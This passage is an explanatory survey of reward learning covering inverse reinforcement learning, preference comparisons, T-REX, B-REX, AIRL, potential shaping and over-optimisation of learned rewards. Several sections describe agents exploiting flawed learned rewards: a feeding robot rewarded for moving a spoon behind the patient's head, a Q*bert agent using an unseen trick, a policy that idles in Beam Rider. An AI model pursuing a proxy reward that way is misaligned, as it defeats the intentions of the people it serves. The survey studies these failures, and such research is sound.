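# Reward functions that fit the training data but misjudge new situations, and how explanations and other signals help choose among them

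## What does it mean for a reward function to be right in training and wrong elsewhere?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program infers what people want from evidence about their preferences, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. The evidence may be demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two attempts at it, or both. The agent uses it to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is, and then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Many reward functions can fit the same evidence, and some of them give wrong numbers in situations the evidence did not contain.

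Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. The car learns from recorded trips, and in those recordings the driver always stops when a person crosses the road with dogs. Dogs rarely cross a road without a person, so the recordings happen to include no dog on its own. Four reward functions fit this record equally well, since each gives the same penalty for failing to stop in the recorded scene. Read literally, they lead to different driving everywhere else:

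| Reward function | Person with dogs (recorded) | Dog alone | Person alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for people | stops | drives on | stops | drives on |
| Stop for people with dogs | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| Stop for people or dogs (intended) | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| Stop for any object | stops | stops | stops | stops |

The training data cover only the first column of outcomes, where all four rows agree. A test with a dog crossing alone would show that the first two functions are wrong. The last function would pass that test but is also wrong, because it leads to braking for litter.

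### States, policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment. For the car, it lists the location and whether a person, a dog, both or some harmless object is in the road. In each state the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through, often with its actions included. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

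The reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers along it. When an agent plans over a long future, it commonly multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected sum. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning the "What?", which is the objective given by the reward function, from learning the "How?", which is the policy's skill at achieving it.

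Suppose each of the four reward functions for the car is a weighted sum of features of the state, and driving on past the person with dogs has a reward of −1. "Stop for people" puts a weight of −1 on the feature "person". "Stop for people with dogs" puts −1 on "person and dog together". "Stop for people or dogs" puts −1 on "person" and −1 on "dog", then adds 1 when both are present so that one crossing isn't counted twice. "Stop for any object" puts −1 on "something in the road". All of these features are present in the recorded scene, so each function gives −1 for driving on. With a dog alone, the functions differ, giving 0, 0, −1 and −1 in the same order.

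The recordings therefore determine the sum of the weights on features that are active together, but not how that sum is divided among them. The link between "person" and "stop" in this record is partly a spurious correlation, because it holds every time even though the person is not the only reason for stopping. A car that learns to attend only to the person makes no mistake until it meets a situation where the features don't appear together.

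### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL to revealed preference in economics. IRL requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, for example that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so with some random error.

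How much a wrong reward function matters depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate point out that if the aim is only to copy a demonstrator, the inferred reward need not match the person's real intentions as long as it helps the copying. If the aim is to learn what the person wants, the reward must match those intentions as closely as possible. The car needs this closer match because its designers want it to handle crossings that no driver demonstrated.

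### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. Few could steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, but most could tell which of two attempts came closer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a system that uses this ability. Human raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, typically answering in three to five seconds. One neural network learned to predict their choices, and a second, the policy, trained on the rewards the first produced. The policy learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback. A reward function fitted to human judgements in this way is called a reward model.

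To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. It makes the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depend on the total reward of each:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

Dividing through by the numerator gives an equivalent form, 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B)))), which depends only on the difference between the two totals. The number β measures how reliably people pick the trajectory with more reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never pick the worse one.

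If β = 1 and the total rewards are 3 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, that a person prefers A. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same probability, so we cannot infer the absolute level of reward from such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and keeps the prediction from exceeding 0.95.

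Training works backwards from the choices people made, adjusting the reward function until the formula gives those choices the highest possible probability. This procedure uses no information about why a rater preferred one clip to the other.

### How the two approaches meet

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that one formula covers both comparisons and demonstrations. In a comparison, a person chooses between two trajectories. In a demonstration, the person implicitly chooses one trajectory out of all those they could have performed. In both cases, the probability of the choice is exp(β·R) for the chosen trajectory, divided by the sum of the same quantity over every available option. A demonstration can therefore rule out more reward functions than a single comparison, but interpreting it requires guessing what the person's options were.

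IRL from ranked trajectories combines the two in practice. The agent receives several ranked attempts at a task, all of which may be poor. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, T-REX. Earlier IRL methods fit a reward function under which the demonstrations seemed close to optimal, so an agent that learned from a clumsy demonstrator tended to be clumsy too. T-REX instead fits a reward function to the ranking, so whatever improves from the worst attempt to the best should earn more reward.

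The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick two trajectories at random from the ranking, and cut a short excerpt from each.
2. Run every state in both excerpts through a neural network that outputs a reward, and add up the outputs for each excerpt.
3. Put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjust the network so that the excerpt from the higher-ranked trajectory becomes the more probable choice.
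4. After many such pairs, train a policy by reinforcement learning on the finished reward function.

Brown and colleagues used as few as nine demonstrations in one simulated running task, taken from partly trained programs rather than people. Across their robot and Atari benchmarks, the resulting agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method is still in use. For example, *TROFI* (2025) applies it to a ranked subset of a fixed dataset.

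That success depends on the features T-REX finds, which rise and fall with the ranking, continuing to matter beyond the demonstrations. If such a feature is the real reason for the ranking, the agent can outperform the demonstrators, but if it only accompanied the real reason, extrapolating from it extends the mistake to new situations. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the learned reward could overfit the rankings, though in their tests it extrapolated well.

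### The data-consistent reward set

Mahmud and colleagues work in this ranked setting, and they give a precise name to the reward functions that survive the evidence. Let D be a dataset of ranked pairs of trajectories. The data-consistent reward set, which they write Δ(D), contains every reward function that ranks the training trajectories as the data rank them:

Δ(D) = { R : R(better trajectory) > R(worse trajectory), for every ranked pair in D }

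Even one ranked pair of trajectories rules out the reward function that gives zero reward everywhere. That function has long been a problem for IRL because it makes any demonstration look optimal, but it cannot rank one trajectory above another. If all the rankings are correct, the set of reward functions consistent with them includes the intended one. Reward ambiguity is the size of this set, measured by the number of functions in it or, when they form a continuum, by its volume.

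A data-consistent but wrong reward function fits the training data but misjudges novel states. Mahmud and colleagues call such functions "deceptive", though they don't mean that any intent is involved. A state can be novel because it combines familiar features in a new way. The car's training data included plenty of dogs, but never a dog without a person. In other cases, an entire feature is missing from training, as with a robot that has never encountered lava and so couldn't learn whether it is good or bad.

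The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more recordings of the same kind do not help choose among the four functions. Compare a trip on which the car stops for the person with dogs and a trip on which it drives on. All four functions give the first trip 0 and the second −1, so with β = 1 each predicts the driver's preference with probability 0.73. A hundred more such recordings would change the likelihood of each function by the same factor. If the four were equally plausible at the start, they remain so, and something other than the evidence, such as the random starting point of a neural network, decides which one the car learns. Mathematicians have also shown that some of this ambiguity persists even with unlimited data. One could record the missing cases, but Mahmud and colleagues observe that some situations are too dangerous or impractical to stage. In their method, REVEALE, a person judges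 the agent's explanations of its reward.

Testing on data held back from training, the usual check in machine learning, doesn't offer much protection either if the held-back trajectories come from the same source, because they share its gaps. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The reward model should have learned to reward a smaller distance between spoon and mouth. Instead, it learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position, which becomes negative and keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. Almost every training trajectory kept the spoon in front of the face, where the two quantities agree, and the model ranked 97.6% of the held-back pairs of trajectories correctly. But it gave its highest rewards when the spoon was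 moving behind the patient's head.

### Three other ways to go wrong

Wrong labels are a separate problem. In the car example, every recorded preference is correct, so the intended function fits them all. If a pair is mislabelled, the intended function may no longer fit the data. Such labels may be common in the data used to train language models. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error detector over five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.44% and 47.77% of the examples as suspect. These figures are rough estimates because the detector can flag labels that aren't wrong, particularly where reasonable people disagree.

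A wrong model of how people choose can also lead to the wrong reward function, even when the data are plentiful and accurate. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that people give extra weight to the immediate present. A method with the wrong assumption may wrongly infer that someone who keeps putting off a task does not care about it.

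Finally, a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure generally as a system keeping its skills in a new setting but using them to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021), a program earns reward only for collecting a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters move the coin, the program still runs to the end of the level.

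The two failures can look identical to an observer, since the car drives past the dog in either case. An engineer can tell them apart by computing the learned reward for driving on. If that reward includes no penalty, the reward function is wrong, and a better-trained policy would only follow it more closely. If it includes the proper penalty and the car still drives on, the policy is at fault.

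## Why can demonstrations and comparisons, even together, leave the reward function open?

An agent that learns from people observes their actions or their choices between trajectories, but never the reward itself. These actions and choices depend only on some properties of the reward function, such as which action is best or which trajectory has the higher total reward. Reward functions that share those properties produce the same evidence, so collecting more of it doesn't help the agent distinguish between them. Gaps in the data, such as the missing recording of a dog alone, leave even more reward functions possible.

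### Reward functions that explain any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every action then leads to zero. If two reward functions meet it, so does their sum, and so does either multiplied by a positive number. The observed behaviour is therefore consistent with a whole region of reward functions, including the zero function and others that differ in almost everything except that they make the demonstrator's policy optimal.

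Ng and Russell needed a further rule to choose from this region. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the rule as requiring the demonstrator's total reward to exceed that of any alternative policy by a margin. This excludes the zero function, but the margin is an assumption and adds no evidence about what the person wanted. If someone takes the motorway because it saves two minutes, the rule could select a reward function that heavily penalises side roads.

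### Potential shaping

Ranked trajectories rule out the zero function, as the previous section explained, but they leave a subtler ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it for a practical reason in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Engineers often add small bonuses to a reward function to help an agent learn faster. If the agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal without a matching penalty for steps away, it can keep collecting the bonus by walking in circles. Ng and colleagues asked which additions never change the best policy.

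Their answer gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus a correction:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is safe because the potentials of intermediate states cancel when we add up the discounted corrections along a trajectory. Each one is added when the agent arrives at the state and subtracted when it leaves. After T steps, the total correction is γ^T·Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state). With γ below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero in a long task. The second is the same for every trajectory from that starting state, so it changes the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

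Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a different policy best unless one assumes more about the environment.

The same freedom that helps a designer makes it harder for an observer to infer the reward. Two people can behave identically even if one cares only about reaching a destination and the other also enjoys each step closer and dislikes each step back equally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers demonstrators who favour better actions without always taking the best one. If the reward may depend on both state and action, their behaviour in one environment determines it only up to a potential, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite lists of states to continuous ones. Its theorem also leaves the reward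 undetermined for anything the demonstrator has no chance of doing.

### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what ambiguity about the reward function remains with each common kind of evidence. They assumed unlimited data and an agent that knows exactly how people's behaviour depends on their reward. The table gives their main results. A "move" is a state, an action and the next state, and it is reachable if it can occur on some trajectory from a starting state.

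| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |
| Demonstrations by someone who makes random errors | Potential shaping, redistribution between chance outcomes, and any change to unreachable moves |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and any change to unreachable moves |
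| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without errors | At least the changes in the row above, and multiplication by a positive constant |
| Comparisons of any two excerpts, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only changes to moves that are impossible in the environment |

Reward can be redistributed between chance outcomes when it depends on the state an action leads to. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 for those states average 5, as do rewards of 5 and 5, or −100 and 110. A demonstrator who compares actions by their average reward behaves the same way in all three cases.

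People's errors make comparisons more informative under the Bradley-Terry model. If a person prefers A to B 88% of the time, that rate reveals how far apart the total rewards of A and B are, whereas the choices of a person who never errs reveal only which total is larger. Skalse and colleagues caution that this benefit depends on the errors following the model's formula, which many other kinds of error would not do. The data-consistent reward set defined by Mahmud and colleagues uses only the order of trajectories, so it does not have this benefit.

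The last row gives the most hopeful result because it leaves nothing of practical importance open. But it requires people to compare every possible pair of excerpts, including a single move against an empty excerpt, often enough to reveal the exact probability of each choice. A dog could cross a real road alone, but a record without such a crossing contains none of the comparisons that would determine its reward.

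*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that rewards are easier to identify if people judge an excerpt by its regret, meaning how far its choices fall short of the best available, than if they judge it by its total reward. The Bradley-Terry formula used by T-REX assumes that people judge by total reward.

### When the ambiguity is harmless, and when it isn't

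An agent that will stay in the environment it learned in needs only a reward function that leads to the right policy there. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are precise enough for this. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because the order of someone's preferences doesn't determine how they weigh risks. We can know that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water without knowing whether they would give up a guaranteed coffee for an even chance of tea or water.

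The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they rank policies differently. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay by Joar Skalse, notes that two functions can be very far apart numerically and still rank all policies alike, or be almost equal and rank them in opposite orders. For example, multiplying every reward by a million changes no decision, but when all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers and can reverse every decision.

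Trouble starts when the dynamics change, that is, when actions begin to lead to different states. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states. An agent starts in S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. From either one it returns to S. Give S a potential of 0, A a potential of 1 and B a potential of −1, and set γ to 1. The shaping formula then moves each reward from the way back to the way out:

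| Move in training | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to A, by action a | 0 | +1 |
| A back to S | +1 | 0 |
| S to B, by action b | 0 | −1 |
| B back to S | −1 | 0 |

Under both functions, the best policy always takes action a and gets a reward of 1 per round trip. If the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, b becomes the better action under the true reward. But the agent has learned the shaped reward as a function of the state and the action, so it still gets +1 for taking a in S. It therefore keeps visiting B, and each trip loses 1 in true reward while adding 1 in shaped reward.

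Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is worse for rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the data don't determine how reward is distributed among an action's possible outcomes, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. In the example with an average of 5, suppose the new environment always produces the first outcome. The action is then worth 0, 5 or −100, depending on which of the three reward functions the agent learned, and no amount of training data could have distinguished between them.

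Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove that a reward can be disentangled from every possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. They also prove a partial converse. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned one produces the right policy in training, then the two rewards differ only by a constant, provided that the training environment connects its states closely enough. Two states count as connected if some third state can lead to either in one step, and chains of such connections must join all the states. Some condition of this kind is needed because in an environment with only one action per state, for example, there is no choice to observe, so behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

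Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the idea into training:

1. A policy acts in the environment, and a classifier learns to tell its moves from the expert's.
2. The classifier's score for a move has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is a reward that depends only on the state and h absorbs potential shaping.
3. The policy trains on the classifier's output and so comes to resemble the expert more closely.
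4. After many rounds, the designers discard h and train a new policy on g in the changed environment.

Fu and colleagues tested this in a maze whose wall moved after the reward had been learned. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored −8.8, close to the −8.5 of a policy trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, the score was −31.2, because the reward encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. In a simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs, the state-only reward led to a score of 130 and the action-dependent one to −41, compared with 316 for the true reward. The restriction can also lower scores when the environment stays the same, as on a running task where it reduced AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

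Disentangling helps when actions have new consequences, but it doesn't provide evidence about states missing from training. Even if the car's reward depended only on what is in the road, the car could still have no basis for valuing a dog alone.

### Two features that always occur together

When two features always appear together in training, comparisons can determine their combined weight but not how it divides between them. Suppose that stopping at a crossing is worth 0, and driving on is worth w_person if a person is in the road, w_dog if a dog is, and the sum of the two if both are. If people and dogs always appear together in training, every comparison depends only on the sum. With β fixed at 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine that sum exactly. If it is −10, the data fit a w_person of −10 and a w_dog of 0, but also 0 and −10, or −5 and −5. They also fit −30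 and 20, which would reward the car for driving on when only a dog is in the road.

Now suppose that, before seeing any data, the agent assigns each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. It then gives a 50% chance to w_dog being zero or positive, in which case it has no reason to stop for a dog alone. Learning that the sum is −10 changes the distribution of w_dog in two ways:

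- Its mean becomes half the sum, −5.
- Its variance falls by half, from 100 to 50, so its standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1.

Zero is now about 0.71 standard deviations (5/7.1) above the mean, which leaves a 24% chance that w_dog is zero or positive. Further recordings don't lower this probability, because they only measure the sum again.

A single recording of a different kind lowers the 24% far more. If it shows the driver stopping for a dog alone, and the agent treats this as one Bradley-Terry choice with β = 1, the figure falls to about 3.5%.

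Most systems fit a single set of weights instead of keeping a whole distribution, and add a penalty on large weights, commonly proportional to w_person² + w_dog². A slight penalty has no noticeable effect on the sum of the two weights, but it determines how that sum is split between them. Among all pairs that add up to −10, −5 and −5 have the smallest sum of squares, 50, compared with 100 for −10 and 0. The car therefore gives −5 to driving on at a dog alone, and it stops.

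The data do not determine that sensible-looking split. Suppose an engineer records the presence of a dog as 2 instead of 1, which changes nothing about the road or the driver. To fit the data, w_person + 2·w_dog must now equal −10, and the pair of weights with the smallest sum of squares is −2 and −4. Driving on now has a reward of −8 when only a dog is present, and −2 when only a person is. With the original coding, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values would not determine the split at all, because every split between two weights of zero or below has a penalty of exactly 10.

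Other assumptions can fill the same gap, such as those named in the title of the 2025 paper *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*. Such an assumption can lead to the right reward if it is true of the person's preferences, but if it is false, the agent may learn a wrong reward that fits the data just as well.

### How far T-REX extrapolated

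A learning method may still find a good reward function when the data also fit bad ones. T-REX, the method that fits a reward to ranked trajectories, often did. In the 2019 experiments by Brown and colleagues, it beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 32,346 in Q*bert, where the best scored 800. The learned reward also agreed well with the true score in five games on trajectories better than any demonstration.

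T-REX could also learn from imperfect rankings. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare the demonstrations, their rankings agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

The method succeeded partly because the agent played the same game it had learned from, so the dynamics did not change, and partly because the demonstrations came from successive stages of a program's training, so they varied in many ways at once. In most games, Brown and colleagues also paired excerpts so that the one from the better trajectory never started earlier than the other. This biases the method towards rewards that grow as the game goes on, which helps in games where later screens mean progress, but a different task might need the opposite assumption.

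In the other three games, the learned reward matched the score less well. In Pong, it favoured long games with no clear winner. In Hero, the agent scored nothing, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. Q*bert shows that a high score is weak evidence that the reward function is right. The agent did very well there with a reward that extrapolated poorly. It had found a repeatable way to score by making an enemy jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations contained.

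### Keeping many reward functions with B-REX

T-REX returns a single reward function and gives no indication of how many others fit equally well. Bayesian REX, or B-REX, returns a large sample of them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, designed it to work as follows:

1. Train a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 numbers, or features. The network learns from the ranking and from several other tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or the time between two screens.
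2. Freeze these features and define the reward of a screen as a weighted sum of them. The total reward of a demonstration is then the same weighted sum of its total features, which the program computes only once.
3. Start from one set of weights and repeatedly propose a small random change. Use the Bradley-Terry formula to compare how probable the known rankings are before and after the change. Accept every improvement, and occasionally accept a change for the worse.
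4. Keep the weights from each step. Reward functions that fit the rankings better appear more often in the resulting sample.
5. To judge a policy, compute its average total features and apply every set of weights in the sample. This gives a range of predicted rewards instead of a single number.

B-REX used the 66 ranked pairs from twelve demonstrations to sample 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian IRL methods had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each new candidate, which takes more than ten hours for an Atari game. A policy trained on the average of the sampled reward functions beat the best demonstration in all five games tested.

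The sample also showed where the rankings had left the reward open. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the reward functions that fit the rankings disagreed widely about a policy that did nothing, which kept the game going until it timed out. The policy's average predicted reward was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best partly trained policy, although its true score was zero. The fifth percentile of its predicted reward, which 95% of the sampled reward functions exceeded, was −1,557.

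In Breakout, this warning was misleading. Brown and colleagues compared six policies, one of which never released the ball. The table shows the predicted rewards for three of the six, before and after the researchers added two more ranked trajectories.

| Breakout policy | True score | Average prediction, before and after | Fifth percentile, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2, then −5.0 | 1.0, then −13.5 |
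| Best of four partly trained on the true score | 41 | 13.9, then 26.3 | 6.2, then 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable learned reward | 401 | 98.2, then 606.8 | −370.2, then 289.1 |

With only the twelve original demonstrations, judging policies by the fifth percentile would have ranked the best policy last, behind one that never released the ball. According to Brown and colleagues, the likely reason is that the best demonstration had scored only 32 and none had reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower layers. They then added one trajectory from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the policy that never released the ball, ranked below them. These additions corrected the ranking of both policies because they showed behavior missing from the original twelve.

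B-REX can measure uncertainty only about the features its network has learned. If the network represented a person and a dog by the same number, every reward function in the sample would treat them alike, and that agreement would not be evidence that they should be treated alike.

### Joining demonstrations with comparisons

Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot. They add that, within a single environment, most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities. In the two-weight car example, demonstrations of a driver stopping for people with dogs and comparisons of such trips both depend on the sum of the weights, so combining them adds nothing.

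In a large early experiment, combining demonstrations and comparisons helped, though mainly for another reason. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained a policy to imitate an expert player. They then improved it much as Christiano and colleagues had done, with annotators comparing new clips as the policy changed. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of human annotators.

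With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before scoring any points, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

Ibarz and colleagues explain this benefit largely through exploration. An agent that acts at random sees little of such a game, so its clips look alike and comparing them gives almost no information. The demonstrations took the agent to places where the clips differed, which gave people a wider range of situations to judge. But adding poor demonstrations could lower the agent's score, as it did in Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly. In Breakout, the score fell when the team automatically labelled the demonstrations as better than the agent's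 early clips, because the human player had never learned to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

New comparisons during training mattered for the same reason. Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, and results in three games were much worse than before. The new agent reached states where the model's rewards were wrong. In the original procedure, annotators would have seen clips of those states and ranked them lower.

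*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan et al., 2019) introduced DemPref, a method in which a robot uses demonstrations to form a rough initial distribution over reward functions, then refines it by asking a person to compare trajectories the robot has selected. In simulations, DemPref was significantly more efficient than a standard method that learned from selected comparisons alone. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), also considered how easily people could answer each question.

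In the two-weight example, demonstrations would narrow the possibilities to the line where the weights add up to −10. Another question about a person with a dog would not narrow them further. A question about a dog alone would rule out part of the line, but only if the robot can produce a trajectory with only a dog, at least in simulation, for a person to judge.

### Varying the task

Theory also supports the idea that changing the situation can help determine the reward. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof about learning in several environments. If their dynamics differ enough that their tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to a new environment, even if it isn't fully identified. Without enough variation, the data may not determine even an approximate substitute for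 the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another's policy, and finds that observing a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient to learn a reward that leads to even approximately the same responses.

The strongest positive result comes from Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a person whose underlying preferences stay the same across many tasks, while each task adds its own known reward. For a driver, courtesy to pedestrians would be an underlying preference, and a reward for parking successfully would belong to the task. The agent cannot identify the underlying reward from one task, but if it can design the tasks, it can identify that reward to any accuracy, apart from a constant that does not affect decisions.

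The proof uses a simple game in which the person can either stay in each state or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty to the reward for staying and observes the choice. The sum of the hidden reward and this adjustment must be at least zero if the person stays, and zero or less if the person leaves. Each observation halves the range of possible rewards for that state. If the hidden reward lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. The agent can test every state in the same task, so the number of tasks does not grow with the number of states.

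This method requires a designer who can place the person in every relevant state and change the reward there at will. Amin and colleagues therefore also analyse an agent that has to accept whatever tasks it is given. In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If that policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the agent discards the reward functions that the demonstration contradicts. With d unknown weights, the agent makes at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) such mistakes, whatever the sequence of tasks. For any learning method, some sequence of tasks leads to at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes.

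If the tasks hardly vary, this agent may never identify the reward, but it will seldom need to, since it can repeat what the person showed it. When an unfamiliar task arrives, the agent learns something new about the reward only after proposing a policy significantly worse than the person's own. The bound limits how often this happens, but each mistake can be as bad as the size of the rewards allows.

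## What happens when an agent optimises a reward function of this kind?

An agent that optimises a learned reward function searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to settle on behaviour whose reward is overestimated. Such errors remain mainly in situations that the training data rarely or never covered, because no demonstration or comparison corrected them. Optimisation can therefore lead an agent away from the data and towards states where its reward function is least reliable. Researchers working on language models call the result over-optimisation.

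Suppose a car can reach its destination by a main road or by a farm track where dogs run loose. Its training data contain 1,000 trips, only one of them on the track, and its reward model has learned the wrong value for that trip:

| Route | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Farm track | 0.1% | −10 | 2 | 12 |

The average error over the data is 12/1,000, or 0.012. But a policy that optimises the learned reward takes the track every time and loses 11 units of true reward per trip. A test of ranking accuracy would barely reveal the problem. If the main-road trips differ slightly and the model ranks them correctly, it misranks only the 999 pairs that include the track, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 99.8%.

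If a state makes up a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the error in that state can be as large as ε/p, which here is 0.012/0.001, or 12. If half the trips had used each road, an average error of 0.012 would have limited the car's loss to 0.024 per trip. If no trip had used the track, the average error would not have limited the loss.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that a reward function's accurate predictions don't guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

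*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown in terms of correlation. Designers choose a substitute for the true reward because the two rise and fall together under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Optimising the substitute changes the behaviour, which can break the correlation and produce a policy worse than the base policy. The paper proposes penalising the new policy for visiting states in different proportions from the base policy, as measured by the chi-squared divergence. For each state, the square of its share of visits under the new policy is divided by its share under the base policy, and the divergence is the sum of these ratios minus 1.

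For a car that switches from taking the track once in 1,000 trips to taking it always, the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.001 − 1, or 999. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is only about 6.9 for the same switch. Chi-squared also directly bounds the average error under the new policy, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most the root-mean-square error on the old data times the square root of 1 plus the divergence. Here the bound is 0.38 × 31.6, or 12, which is exactly the error on the track.

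### Accurate reward models, poor policies

In 2022, Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot learned to move its spoon behind the patient's head, measured how far predicted and true rewards diverge after optimisation. They took a program that already performed each task well and mixed in random actions, from 0% to 100%, to produce 324 trajectories of varying quality. A computer used the true reward to pick the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 pairs, so the labels were correct. They then fitted a reward model to these labels, trained one policy on the model and another on the true reward, and scored both policies under both rewards.

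| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Learned reward of the two policies | True reward of the two policies | Success rate of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 and 3.4 | −42.7 and −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
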